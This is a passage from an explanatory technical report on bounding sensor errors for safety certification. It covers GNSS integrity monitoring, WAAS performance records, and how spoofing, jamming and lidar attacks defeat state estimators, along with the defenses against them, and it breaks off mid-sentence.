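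ISO 21448, which covers the safety of automated driving functions, allows developers to divide a validation target among redundant channels. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain that this requires either an analysis showing that the channels have no failure modes in common or a statistical model that accounts for their dependence. They add that a fully independent channel for a function as complex as automatic emergency braking is usually neither economical nor desirable. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) nevertheless argues for separate channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Separation lets engineers test each channel alone, which is impossible when one network fuses all the sensors, but fog or a fault in a shared map or clock can still cause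 errors in both channels.

The choice of statistical model can matter as much as the data. Betschinske and colleagues describe earlier work that used a beta-binomial model, in which all sensors share a failure probability that varies from one occasion to the next. With an average miss rate of 10⁻³ and a correlation of 0.05, the probability that two sensors miss together is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, the same as in the 5% shared-cause model. For three sensors, the beta-binomial model gives about 5 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the shared-cause model gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ if the cause disables all three. Data on pairs of sensors fit both models equally well, so an assessor who has only such data should use the higher figure.

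## Certified error bounds in satellite navigation

Aviation regulators already accept a safety claim that is based on an explicit sensor model. An aircraft may descend through cloud to 200 feet (61 m) above the runway on satellite guidance if its receiver can compute a small enough bound on its position error. The risk that the error becomes dangerous without a timely warning must stay below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach.

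### The pseudorange and its errors

Each satellite of the US Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcasts its orbit and the time. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light, c, to get a pseudorange:

ρ = r + c(δ_r − δ_s) + I + T + M + v

Here r is the true distance, and δ_r and δ_s are the clock errors of the receiver and the satellite. The other terms are the delays in the ionosphere and troposphere, the effect of reflected signals, and receiver noise. A receiver clock that is off by one microsecond shifts every pseudorange by 300 m. The receiver therefore solves for its clock error along with its three coordinates, which takes at least four satellites.

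| Error | Cause | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and orbit | The satellite's broadcast time or position is slightly wrong | Ground stations measure it and send corrections |
| Ionosphere | Charged particles in the upper atmosphere delay the signal | A correction map, or measurement on two frequencies |
| Troposphere | The lower atmosphere delays the signal | A standard model |
| Multipath | Reflections reach the antenna | Averaging, and careful placement of the antenna |
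| Receiver noise | Noise in the electronics | Averaging |

The sensor model describes the errors that remain after these corrections. Trilles, Maliet and colleagues explain in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* that the aviation standard treats these errors as independent and adds their variances to get one variance per satellite.

### The limits for an approach

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the requirements. Its *Amendment No. 85 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* (2010) gives the figures for a Category I approach, which normally has a decision height of 200 feet.

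| Term | Meaning | Approach to 200 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | The largest error the operation can tolerate | 40 m horizontal, 35 m vertical |
| Time to alert | How long a dangerous error may last before the pilot gets a warning | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | The probability of a dangerous error without a timely warning | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Protection level | The receiver's own bound on its error | Computed in flight, must not exceed the alert limit |

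The vertical limit ranges from 10 to 35 m, and any value above 10 m requires a safety analysis of the specific system. ICAO derived the 35 m by checking that an aircraft with a constant height error of that size would still clear obstacles. This check assumes that the pilot uses a barometric altimeter, which doesn't depend on the satellites, to decide when to break off the descent. Trials showed that errors above 15 m can make the landing itself harder, so ICAO also suggests that the probability of an error above 10 m should be below 10⁻⁷ without a fault, and the probability of an error above 15 m should be below 10⁻⁵ with a system failure.

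The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves such approaches under the name LPV-200. A 2010 report by an FAA expert panel divides the integrity risk evenly, which leaves 10⁻⁷ for vertical errors, usually the harder ones to bound.

### Computing a vertical protection level

The receiver estimates its position by weighted least squares, so its height error is a weighted sum of the pseudorange errors. The weights depend only on the satellites' directions and the assumed variances.

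Suppose one satellite is directly overhead and four are 30° above the horizon, in the north, east, south and west. Climbing 1 m shortens the overhead range by 1 m and each of the others by 0.5 m, while an error in the receiver's clock changes all five equally. The receiver can therefore find its height from twice the difference between the average of the four low ranges and the overhead range. An error in the overhead range has weight −2 in the height, and an error in each low range has weight 0.5.

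If each range has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.9 m, the standard deviation of the height is

0.9 × √(2² + 4 × 0.5²) = 2.0 m.

A Gaussian error exceeds K standard deviations in either direction with probability erfc(K/√2), where erfc is the complementary error function. A probability of 10⁻⁷ gives K = 5.33, so the vertical protection level is 5.33 × 2.0 m = 10.7 m. This is below 35 m, so the approach may continue. If a satellite sets behind a mountain, the weights change and the receiver computes a new level.

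This calculation is only valid if the errors are Gaussian out to 5.33 standard deviations, and real range errors generally aren't.

### Overbounding

In 2000 Bruce DeCleene published overbounding, a way to keep the simple calculation without assuming that real errors are Gaussian. A Gaussian overbounds an error if, for every distance a, it gives at least as much probability to errors beyond a on each side as the real distribution does. Engineers look for the narrowest Gaussian that meets this condition, as *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025) describes.

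A Gaussian that bounds each range error at the required probability can still fail to bound a weighted sum of those errors. Suppose a range error is always exactly 5 m in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m bounds this error at a probability of 10⁻⁷, where its limit is 5.33 m. If four independent errors of this kind are added with weights of 0.5, the calculated standard deviation is again 1 m, so the limit is still 5.33 m. But the true sum is 10 m in magnitude whenever all four signs agree, which happens 12.5% of the time.

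DeCleene's theorem rules this out. If two independent errors are symmetric about zero and have a single peak there, and so do their overbounds, then any weighted sum of the errors is overbounded by the same weighted sum of the overbounds. The proof replaces one error at a time. Replacing an error Y by its overbound O_Y changes the probability that X + Y falls below −a by

∫₀^∞ [f_X(y − a) − f_X(y + a)] × [P(O_Y > y) − P(Y > y)] dy,

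where f_X is the density of X. The first bracket is never negative because y − a is closer to zero than y + a, and f_X falls away from its peak at zero. The second is never negative because O_Y overbounds Y. The replacement can therefore only increase the probability of a large error. Replacing X by its own overbound works the same way, and the argument extends to any number of satellites. The sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, so a receiver needs only one standard deviation per satellite.

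Real errors violate these conditions. Antennas and signal distortions cause small constant biases, and some errors have lopsided distributions. Trilles and colleagues review methods for handling these violations.

| Method | What it permits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Paired bounds | Biased, lopsided or multi-peaked errors, using one Gaussian shifted left and one shifted right | The possible biases add to the protection level |
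| Excess mass | An easier fit, because each bounding curve may have a total probability above 1 | A larger K |
| Two-step bounds | Biased or lopsided errors, with less caution than paired bounds | A complex fitting procedure that users can't easily check |
| Weak bounds | Lopsided or multi-peaked errors, with a simple test | An extra inflation factor that depends on the number of error terms |
| Core and tail | An unknown distribution beyond the range of the data | A larger K, which becomes infinite if the unknown part is too probable |

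With paired bounds, a possible bias of 0.5 m on every satellite adds 0.5 × (2 + 4 × 0.5) = 2 m to the protection level in the five-satellite example, raising it to 12.7 m. The added 2 m covers the worst combination of bias signs.

A finite test can't reach far enough into the tail, so the core-and-tail method assumes that an unknown error of any size can occur with some small probability. If the combined probability for all satellites is 5 × 10⁻⁸, half the vertical budget, K rises only from 5.33 to 5.45. If it reaches 10⁻⁷, no finite protection level exists. With ten independent error sources, each must therefore have an unknown tail of less than 10⁻⁸, and confirming that takes about 3 × 10⁸ independent samples without seeing an error from that tail. At one independent sample every ten minutes from each of 30 satellites, this would take 190 years. Trilles and colleagues write that, for this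 reason, engineers rarely use the method and often assume that the Gaussian bound holds indefinitely far into the tail. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* also acknowledges that none of these methods solves the problem of not knowing the true distribution.

If the error distribution has heavy tails, a single Gaussian bound has to be very wide. The principal Gaussian overbound in *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) fits a mixture of two Gaussians and bounds the core and the tails separately. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) uses a distribution with much heavier tails. The distribution of a weighted sum of such errors has no simple formula, so the receiver must compute it numerically.

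The above applies to a position computed from one moment's readings. A Kalman filter also uses earlier readings, whose errors are correlated with the current errors. *Overbounding GNSS INS Integration with Unknown Gauss Markov Error Parameters* (2020) warns that overbounds that ignore this correlation may not bound the filter's error.

### Checking satellites against one another

An overbound covers normal errors, but no reasonable Gaussian covers the error from a fault, such as a satellite clock that suddenly starts drifting rapidly. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) looks for faults by comparing measurements from redundant satellites.

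The five-satellite example has one more range than the four unknowns require. After the receiver allows for its estimated position, the north–south pair and the east–west pair should have the same average range. If the east range is 20 m too long, the averages differ by 10 m. If the overhead range is 20 m too long, the two pairs still agree, and the height is wrong by 40 m. Whether the receiver can detect a fault depends on where the satellites are.

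Airliners have used RAIM for many years, but only for horizontal guidance, where the alert limit is 556 m or more. RAIM assumes that at most one satellite is faulty. The FAA panel considered this assumption reasonable for a 556 m limit, but not for a 35 m limit, where smaller faults matter and several could occur together. The panel therefore developed an advanced version (ARAIM) that uses two frequencies and satellites from more than one system, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo.

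*Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) describes ARAIM as an extension of solution separation, which works as follows:

1. List the possible faults, such as one bad satellite or a whole constellation, and give each a prior probability p_k.
2. Compute the position from all satellites. Its height has a standard deviation σ₀.
3. For each fault k, compute the position again without the suspect satellites. Its height has a larger standard deviation σ_k.
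4. Compare each partial solution with the full one, and raise an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold T_k.
5. If there is no alarm, find the protection level PL that solves

2Q(PL/σ₀) + Σ p_k Q((PL − T_k)/σ_k) = 10⁻⁷,

where Q(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds a.

The sum in step 5 requires no assumption about the size of a fault. If fault k is present, it does not affect the partial solution, which excludes the suspect satellites. If there is no alarm, the full solution lies within T_k of the partial one, so the full solution can be off by more than PL only if the partial solution is off by more than PL − T_k.

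Suppose GPS and Galileo each have five satellites in the arrangement described above, and the receiver estimates a separate clock offset for each system. The height estimate has a standard deviation of 2.01 m with either system alone and 1.42 m with both. The difference between the full solution and either partial one also has a standard deviation of 1.42 m. The FAA panel allows a false alarm probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶, which sets the threshold at 4.61 × 1.42 = 6.6 m. Suppose also that each satellite is faulty with a probability of 10⁻⁵. A fault in an overhead satellite matters most, because the other four satellites in its system give no information about height without it, so leaving it out is no better than leaving out the whole system. The table shows how the protection level depends on the prior probability of a fault affecting a whole constellation.

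| Prior probability for each constellation | Vertical protection level |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 11.7 m |
| 10⁻⁴ | 13.2 m |
| 10⁻² | 15.5 m |

A pessimistic prior adds only a few meters to the error bound here, but an optimistic one is dangerous. If the receiver uses 10⁻⁸ when the true value is 10⁻⁴, the risk of exceeding its 11.7 m bound could be as high as 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, or 11 times the budget.

### Who vouches for the prior probabilities

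The receiver can't measure these priors during a flight. The FAA panel proposed an Integrity Support Message, produced with the help of ground receivers, that would contain each satellite's fault rate and the standard deviation of its overbound. The state responsible for the airspace would have to accept the assurances. The panel was concerned about where the message would come from, because a mistake in it could make every aircraft's bound too small. The panel suggested inflating the standard deviations, but noted that inflating them too much would make the system unavailable too often to be useful.

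There is good evidence on how often single satellites have faults. GPS has had about three signal faults a year, or roughly 10⁻⁵ per satellite per hour, and the US government commits to that rate in its GPS performance standard. The panel's analysis of 2008 and 2009 data found that ARAIM would have provided adequate integrity throughout both years.

Faults that affect many satellites are harder to quantify because few have occurred. The panel knew of two cases. In March 1993, control software failed to reconcile the time references of different groups of satellites, and range errors grew over two weeks to as much as 40 m. Civil users hardly noticed, because the US military was then deliberately degrading the civil signal by a comparable amount. From May 28 to June 2, 2002, a wrong value in an ionospheric database caused single-frequency users errors of up to 16 m on several satellites at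 once. The operators corrected both problems.

The panel's hardest case is an error in the parameters that relate the satellites' orbits to the rotating Earth. All the ranges would then be consistent with the same wrong position. Comparing GPS satellites with each other could not detect this error, just as no test on a filter's innovations can detect a bias that has the same effect on the measurements as a shift of the state. A comparison with Galileo could detect it if the two operators obtain their Earth parameters independently.

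### The operating record

The FAA's Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) has the longest record for vertical guidance in the United States. It compares GPS ranges with the known positions of its reference stations on the ground, then sends corrections and error bounds to aircraft through geostationary satellites. The aircraft's receiver uses them to compute its protection levels.

The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025. It checks for "hazardously misleading information", meaning that the true error exceeds the protection level for more than 6.2 seconds. There has been no such event since the system became available to the public in August 2000. The smallest margin of the quarter was at Puerto Vallarta, where the protection level was almost three times the largest horizontal error.

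The bounds are much wider than ordinary errors. At sites in the contiguous United States, the 95th-percentile vertical error ranged from 0.8 to 1.7 m. The 99th-percentile WAAS vertical protection level ranged from 20 to 31 m. Nearly all of this margin covers rare conditions that don't occur in a normal quarter.

Twenty-five years without an event don't establish the target rate on their own. A site monitored continuously for 25 years would have covered about 5.3 million periods of 150 seconds, the length of an approach. Finding no event in them rules out only rates above about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, three times the permitted total. The combined record of the 41 sites in the latest report would easily establish the target rate if the sites were independent, but they share satellites, software and ionospheric storms. The certified figure therefore also depends on the analysis of the error model,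 which is consistent with the record so far.

### When the ionosphere is disturbed

WAAS currently corrects the ionospheric delay with a map based on measurements from its reference stations. During a solar storm, the delay can change sharply over short distances, so the value at a station may be wrong for an aircraft nearby. When WAAS detects such a disturbance, it increases its error bounds, which raises the protection levels.

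From January 19 to 21, 2026, aircraft in the contiguous United States and Alaska lost precision approach service. Lawrence (2026), in *FAA Navigation Programs Update*, reports that WAAS's extreme storm detector tripped on January 21, and the system stopped providing vertical guidance over its whole service area for an extended period. Non-precision approaches, which have much wider limits, continued normally. Smaller disturbances trigger the same mechanism. In the last quarter of 2025, they reduced the 200-foot service somewhere in Canada on most days, but it was still available at least 99.4% of the time at every monitored site in the contiguous United States. India's system responded similarly on a disturbed day in April 2026, when its horizontal protection levels rose from the usual 10–30 m to nearly 75 m, according to Coordinates' *GNSS SBAS Constellation Specific Monthly Analysis Summary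 April 2026* (2026).

Using a second frequency would avoid most of this. The ionospheric delay is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so a receiver that measures both GPS civil aviation frequencies can calculate the delay and remove it. The FAA plans limited dual-frequency service from WAAS in about 2026 and full service in about 2028. Progress on ARAIM has been slower. The FAA panel hoped for worldwide vertical guidance by about 2018, and the European Union and the United States set up the ARAIM Technical Subgroup in 2010 to pursue it. By April 2026, ICAO had produced only initial requirements for horizontal guidance, and the message that carries the priors was still going through the GPS change process.

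WAAS is widely used. Lawrence counts more than 179,000 equipped aircraft and 4,985 published WAAS approach procedures, compared with 1,290 procedures for the older Category I radio landing systems. The FAA is keeping ground-based systems as a backup, partly because of jamming and spoofing.

### What made the certified bound possible

Several features of satellite navigation make its errors much easier to bound than those of most sensors:

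- **A signal designed for ranging.** Each signal identifies its satellite and the time of transmission. A lidar has to guess what its pulse hit.
- **Known geometry.** The broadcast orbits determine how much each range error affects the height, so the receiver can recalculate this at every moment.
- **Few kinds of fault.** Engineers can list most of the ways a satellite or its control system might fail, and satellite faults are rare enough for pairs of independent ones to be negligible.
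- **Constant monitoring from the ground.** Stations at known positions can measure errors directly. The FAA's *GPS SPS Performance Analysis Report #131* (2025) checks GPS against its published standard with data from 28 of them.
- **Decades of data.** The FAA's test team has published GPS performance reports every quarter since 1999.

### Protection levels on city streets

A car needs a much tighter bound than an aircraft. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has a margin of 0.85 m on each side. Keeping its sideways error within that margin, with a 10⁻⁷ risk of exceeding it, would require a standard deviation of 0.16 m. The 99% horizontal protection levels of WAAS in the contiguous United States were 11 to 19 m, at least 12 times that margin.

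Removing the ionospheric delay by combining ranges measured on two frequencies amplifies independent errors about 2.6 times, because the calculation multiplies the first range by 2.26 and subtracts 1.26 times the second. Inside GNSS's *Tight Position Bounding for Automotive Integrity* describes this as an obstacle to using ARAIM in cars, because the amplified errors include multipath and receiver noise.

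Buildings also change the fault model. A satellite's signal may reach the car only after bouncing off a wall, which always makes the range too long. If ten satellites are in view and each has a fault probability of 10⁻⁵, the probability that two are faulty at once is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which the receiver can ignore. On a narrow street, perhaps one signal in ten arrives only by reflection. Even if these reflections were independent, the probability that at least seven of the ten signals are affected would be 9 × 10⁻⁶. That would leave fewer than four good satellites, too few to compute a position. ARAIM with these ten satellites could therefore not reach 10⁻⁷, however well it compared the subsets. It would also have to check 847 subsets just to cover faults in up to six satellites.

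*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) combines satellite ranges with inertial sensors and screens the ranges in several stages. The first stage, a chi-square test, excludes at most two satellites. According to the paper, this test can exclude the wrong satellites when several signals are affected, so later stages check the remaining ranges again. *Urban Road Safety Prediction* (2022) applies ARAIM to roads and includes terms for small constant biases and for fault combinations that the receiver doesn't check.

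The terminology is spreading beyond satellite navigation faster than the evidence to support it. According to *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), the mobile phone industry adopted an integrity framework in its Release 18 standard, so cellular positioning can now use protection levels too. The survey notes that the target risk has to come from a hazard analysis of each application.

### Lidar, cameras and tunnels

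The lidar from the earlier examples has 3 cm of noise, so a naive protection level for one reading would be 5.33 × 3 = 16 cm. But if one pulse in a thousand misses the obstacle and returns from 5 m behind it, a Gaussian overbound needs a standard deviation of at least 1.6 m, and the protection level grows to 8.6 m. The core-and-tail method gives no finite bound, because the unusual readings have a probability of 10⁻³, which exceeds the budget of 10⁻⁷. Treating a miss as a fault and comparing several beams is more promising, though all the beams may miss the same dark, wet car.

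*Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) bounds position error without using probabilities. It assumes that each error stays inside a known ellipsoid and combines the ellipsoids into one that should contain the true position. The final bound adds the uncertainty of the map, the robot's error relative to the map and an allowance for approximations in the calculation. The paper shows the resulting bounds on two public robot datasets. The guarantee holds only if no error leaves its ellipsoid, and a laser pulse that passes through a window could cause an error that does. The method also sets the allowance for approximations by random sampling, which can't rule out rare exceptions.

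*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026), which received funding from an Airbus research group, applies these error bounds to cameras. It cites earlier work with fish-eye cameras and 3D city maps. A landing system could find the corners of a runway in an image and calculate the aircraft's position from them. Redundant corners allow a consistency check like RAIM. But if the software mistakes a taxiway for the runway, all the corners may be consistent with the same wrong position, much as satellite signals can be when they share an Earth orientation error. There is no record of camera errors comparable to the record of satellite faults from which to estimate how often this happens.

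*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) proposes a system for road tunnels, where satellite signals are missing. It would combine cameras with an optical fiber that senses passing vehicles. The vehicle would operate normally while its error bound is below the alert limit and all checks pass, switch to a degraded mode if the bound grows too large, and fall back further if the bound becomes invalid. The proposal does not specify how to calculate the bound. It calls the result only a "candidate" until tests show how often the bound contains the true error, how often it wrongly indicates safety and how quickly the system gives a warning.

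## Sensors under deliberate attack

A sensor model describes how the world normally produces readings, but an attacker can produce the same readings in another way. A counterfeit satellite signal travels at the speed of light and carries data in the right format, so the likelihood p(z|x) does not distinguish it from a real one.

Suppose a ground transmitter sends the five-satellite receiver from the previous section five counterfeit signals that all fit a position 1 km above the true one. The consistency check finds no fault because the five ranges agree, and the receiver still computes a vertical protection level of 10.7 m.

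The obstacle detector fails in the same way. If an attacker triggers several alarms on a clear road, the filter becomes nearly certain that there is an obstacle, as it does with lasting glare. The weight the alarms deserve depends on the probability that an attacker is present, which calibration of the detector cannot measure.

### Counterfeit readings

| Sensor | Interference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
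| Satellite receiver | Jamming: noise drowns out the signals | No position, or a poor one |
| Satellite receiver | Spoofing: counterfeit signals, or real ones replayed with a delay | A false position or time |
| Lidar | Laser pulses from another source | False points, or missing real ones |
| Radar | Transmissions on the radar's own frequency | Ghost objects, or more noise |
| Gyroscope or accelerometer | Sound that makes its tiny moving parts resonate | False rotation or acceleration |

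*You Can't See Me* (2022) describes earlier lidar attacks that injected up to 200 false points to create an object that wasn't there. It then presents attacks that hide real obstacles, which is more dangerous for a car.

A cruder attack floods the lidar with pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar fires its own. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), nearly every pulse the lidar fires then gets several false returns, and the points become almost pure noise. The false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones, so the beam model's random component can't separate the two. That component's weight of 0.05 in the earlier example is also too low, because nearly every reading is now random.

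Whether an attack on a sensor causes a crash depends on the rest of the system. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey that traces attacks from the sensor to the collision, several of the lidar attacks depend on the lidar dominating the sensor fusion.

### Interference with aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The best public figures on sensor attacks concern satellite navigation in aviation. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reports that interference in the airspace of Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden affected 23,438 flights in January 2025 and 41,282 in April. The share of flights affected rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025, and exceeded 42% in some regions. The six states supplied these figures, but the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, also concluded that the source of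 the interference was on Russian territory. In October 2025 ICAO's Assembly condemned Russia and North Korea for such interference.

Most of these flights probably encountered jamming. Spoofing is rarer, but some cases are well documented. Between November 2024 and February 2025, a spoofer in Rostov affected 293 flights, which broadcast more than 21,000 false positions along a circle around the city.

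The problem extends beyond the Baltic. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, listed 43 mainly affected airspace regions for the week to November 25, 2026, with Ankara, the Emirates and Yangon at the top. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, puts GPS signal losses at 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Reported spoofing has risen 193% since 2023 and reported jamming 67%, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) quotes an EASA count of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, and an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher.

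Spoofing is dangerous and hard to count because a receiver that follows counterfeit signals can report a false position as accurate. EASA identifies likely jamming from the accuracy category that each aircraft broadcasts, which drops when the receiver performs poorly. Because a spoofed aircraft can still broadcast a good category, EASA also looks for aircraft whose successive positions imply impossible speeds. In the United States, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the FAA has no real-time detection and can investigate only after someone reports a problem. GAO cites a 2022 episode around Dallas that delayed more than 230 departures.

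### Why fault probabilities lose their meaning

The certified error bounds depend on prior fault probabilities, such as 10⁻⁵ per satellite per hour, which are sensible when faults are rare, random and independent.

Interference is no longer rare in the Baltic region, where its frequency more than tripled in a year. An average over past flights therefore predicts little about the next one. If spoofing affected one approach in a thousand at some airport, the crew and equipment would have to miss fewer than one case in 5,000 to keep the integrity risk below 2 × 10⁻⁷. IATA notes that spoofing sometimes triggers no cockpit warning.

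An attacker can time an attack for when an aircraft is close to the ground, whereas a satellite clock is no more likely to fail then than at any other time. The errors also aren't independent across satellites, because one transmitter can counterfeit all their signals at once.

If ARAIM's list of faults included the case where every signal is counterfeit, no genuine signals would remain to compare against, so the whole prior probability of this fault would count toward the risk. If that probability is above the vertical risk budget of 10⁻⁷, no finite protection level exists. Any smaller probability an analyst enters is a guess about other people's intentions.

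### How far a hidden attacker can move the estimate

A filter that checks its innovations limits how far one false reading can move the estimate. Once the lidar filter from earlier has settled, its innovations have a standard deviation of 0.064 m and its gain is 0.78. With the 99.9% limit, a reading can differ from the prediction by 3.3 standard deviations, or 0.21 m, without triggering an alarm, which moves the estimate by 0.16 m. The next prediction starts from the shifted estimate, so another false reading can move it by another 0.16 m. After six such readings, the estimate can be off by about 1 m.

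A test on the average of several innovations would detect six large ones with the same sign, but a slower attack is much harder to detect. The odometry in this example has an error of 0.05 m between readings, and these errors add up like a random walk, to 0.5 m after 100 readings and 5 m after 10,000. If an attacker spreads a 1 m shift over 100 readings, the discrepancy is two standard deviations, even for the best possible test on all 100 innovations. Over 10,000 readings, or about 17 minutes, it is 0.2 standard deviations, well within the drift that the filter's odometry model predicts.

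Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, derived bounds on this kind of harm for the worst case, in which the attacker controls every sensor and knows the system, the filter and the detector perfectly. The attacker's effect levels off if uncorrected errors die out, as in a chemical reactor whose temperature settles by itself. If an error shrinks by 10% at each step, the total can't exceed ten times what a single step adds. A vehicle's position error doesn't shrink by itself, so it has no such limit.

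Murguia and Ruths also compared the usual single-reading test with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up how far each NIS exceeds an allowance b, set slightly above the normal average, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In the long run, the attacker must keep the NIS down to b instead of the single-reading limit α, which reduces the largest hidden error by a factor of √(α/b). They describe this as at least a factor of two for two-component readings, but their formula gives 1.5 when the single-reading test has a 10% false-alarm rate and 2.1 when the rate is 1%. The CUSUM test therefore slows the attacker, but a vehicle's position error can still grow without limit.

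Some attacks don't change the NIS. *Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation* (2026) considers an attacker who reverses the sign of some innovations on their way to a remote estimator. The NIS squares the innovation, so the sign doesn't affect it. The paper shows, without assuming Gaussian noise, that the harm depends on fixed properties of the system and on one quantity the attacker controls, the share of the innovations' energy that the attacker corrupts.

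### When an honest sensor gets outvoted

An attacker rarely controls every sensor. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) gives the conditions under which an attacker can create an unlimited error in a linear system's state estimate without being detected. Some component of the state must have errors that don't die out, only the compromised sensors may observe that component, and the attacker must be able to push the estimate in that direction. A car that gets its position only from satellites meets these conditions. If the car also matches lidar scans to a map, a large false shift in position will conflict with the lidar match.

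That protection depends on how the filter handles the contradiction. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, studied the localization software of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, which fuses satellite positions, lidar and inertial sensors in a Kalman filter with a chi-square outlier test. They simulated satellite spoofing on recorded drives and found that fusion usually helped. In 71% of cases, even the strongest attack they considered moved the estimate by less than 50 cm, while leaving the road takes a shift of more than 90 cm.

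In the remaining cases, the deviation sometimes grew exponentially to more than 2 m. This happened when sensor noise or algorithm errors made the filter unusually uncertain. An uncertain filter has a high gain and a wide alarm limit, so it follows the false positions. Once the estimate has moved far enough, the filter rejects the lidar's correct position as an outlier. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over.

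With the best settings for the attacker, a two-minute attack could push the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on each of six recordings. With settings chosen in advance from other data, the average was 84%. The tests replayed recorded data and assumed the attacker knew the car's position accurately, so success on a real road could be lower. But the flaw is in the design of the filter, which compares each sensor with an estimate that the attacker has already moved. Comparing the satellite and lidar positions directly would not depend on that estimate.

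### Authenticating the signal

Each defense looks for a property of the real signal that an attacker can't copy. Authentication relies on a secret. Europe's Galileo system uses a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) to attach cryptographic proof to its navigation data. EUSPA, the EU's space program agency, says in *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* that the service became operational on July 24, 2025, after public testing that began in November 2021. The European Space Agency notes that many receivers need only a software update to use it. EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) announces plans to cover more Galileo data and the navigation data that GPS broadcasts.

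OSNMA verifies the source of the data, but a receiver calculates its position from the signal's arrival time. A replayed signal passes the check because its data is genuine. IALA, the international body for marine navigation aids, cautions that OSNMA makes spoofing easier to detect but doesn't prevent it or protect against jamming.

A second Galileo service protects the ranging signal itself. The receiver downloads encrypted extracts of a secret code in advance and records the signal. Once OSNMA publishes the key, the receiver decrypts the extracts and checks the signal against them. An attacker can't generate the code before then. EUSPA's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) reports that testing began on December 3, 2025, and that encryption should cover all Galileo satellites within 2026. An attacker could still relay the encrypted signal live, but this adds a delay that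 a receiver with a good independent clock may detect.

Authenticating sensor readings is useful even if it happens only occasionally. Jovanov and Pajic prove that if enough consecutive readings are authenticated at regular intervals, a hidden attacker cannot cause an unlimited error in a linear system, even if every sensor is compromised in between. In three automotive case studies, authenticating less than 10% of messages was enough for acceptable control.

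In the lidar example, one authenticated reading at a time is enough. The attacker has to bring the estimate back to within about 0.2 m of the truth before each one, or the innovation will trigger the alarm. Between authenticated readings, the error can reach about 0.9 m if one reading in ten is authenticated, and about 8 m if one in a hundred is. Both figures assume the attacker knows the schedule. If the authenticated readings come at unpredictable times, the attacker can't plan the return and risks detection whenever the error is large.

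### Direction, motion and random pulses

Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer transmits from one place. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) uses this difference to detect spoofing without special antennas. When an aircraft banks, signals from some real satellites become stronger and others weaker. With a single fixed transmitter, all the counterfeit signals were strongest when the antenna was level and weaker when it tilted to either side. The method assumes a single transmitter, and several in different directions could imitate the real pattern more closely.

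Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so a radio transmitter can't affect them directly. They can expose a sudden jump in the satellite-derived position, but their own drift hides slow changes, as odometry drift did in the lidar example. If the odometry were twice as accurate, an attacker would need four times as many readings to stay equally well hidden.

This check also requires inertial estimates that haven't already been corrected with satellite data. Many aircraft combine inertial and satellite data, and EASA lists errors in the combined position among the symptoms of spoofing. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after interference. Both organizations therefore advise crews to check their position against ground-based radio beacons, which are also independent of the satellites.

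*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that injects false lidar points to mislead a vehicle about its own position. The attack relies on knowing the lidar's scan pattern. The paper names lidars that vary their pulses at random and accept only matching echoes as a promising defense. The paper's own software defense suppressed abrupt position errors, but its settings are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

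*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes that adaptive flooding attacks still work against lidars that fingerprint their pulses with random timing alone. It proposes a chip that randomizes more than one property of each pulse. The attacker may know the design but must not be able to predict the random values for each shot. That requirement is a much better basis for a safety argument than an estimate of how often attacks happen, because engineers can test a random number generator.

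### Treating the attacker as a free choice

Since nobody can justify a probability for an attack, the alternative is to let the attacker do anything within stated limits and prove safety for every possibility. Jovanov and Pajic write the readings as

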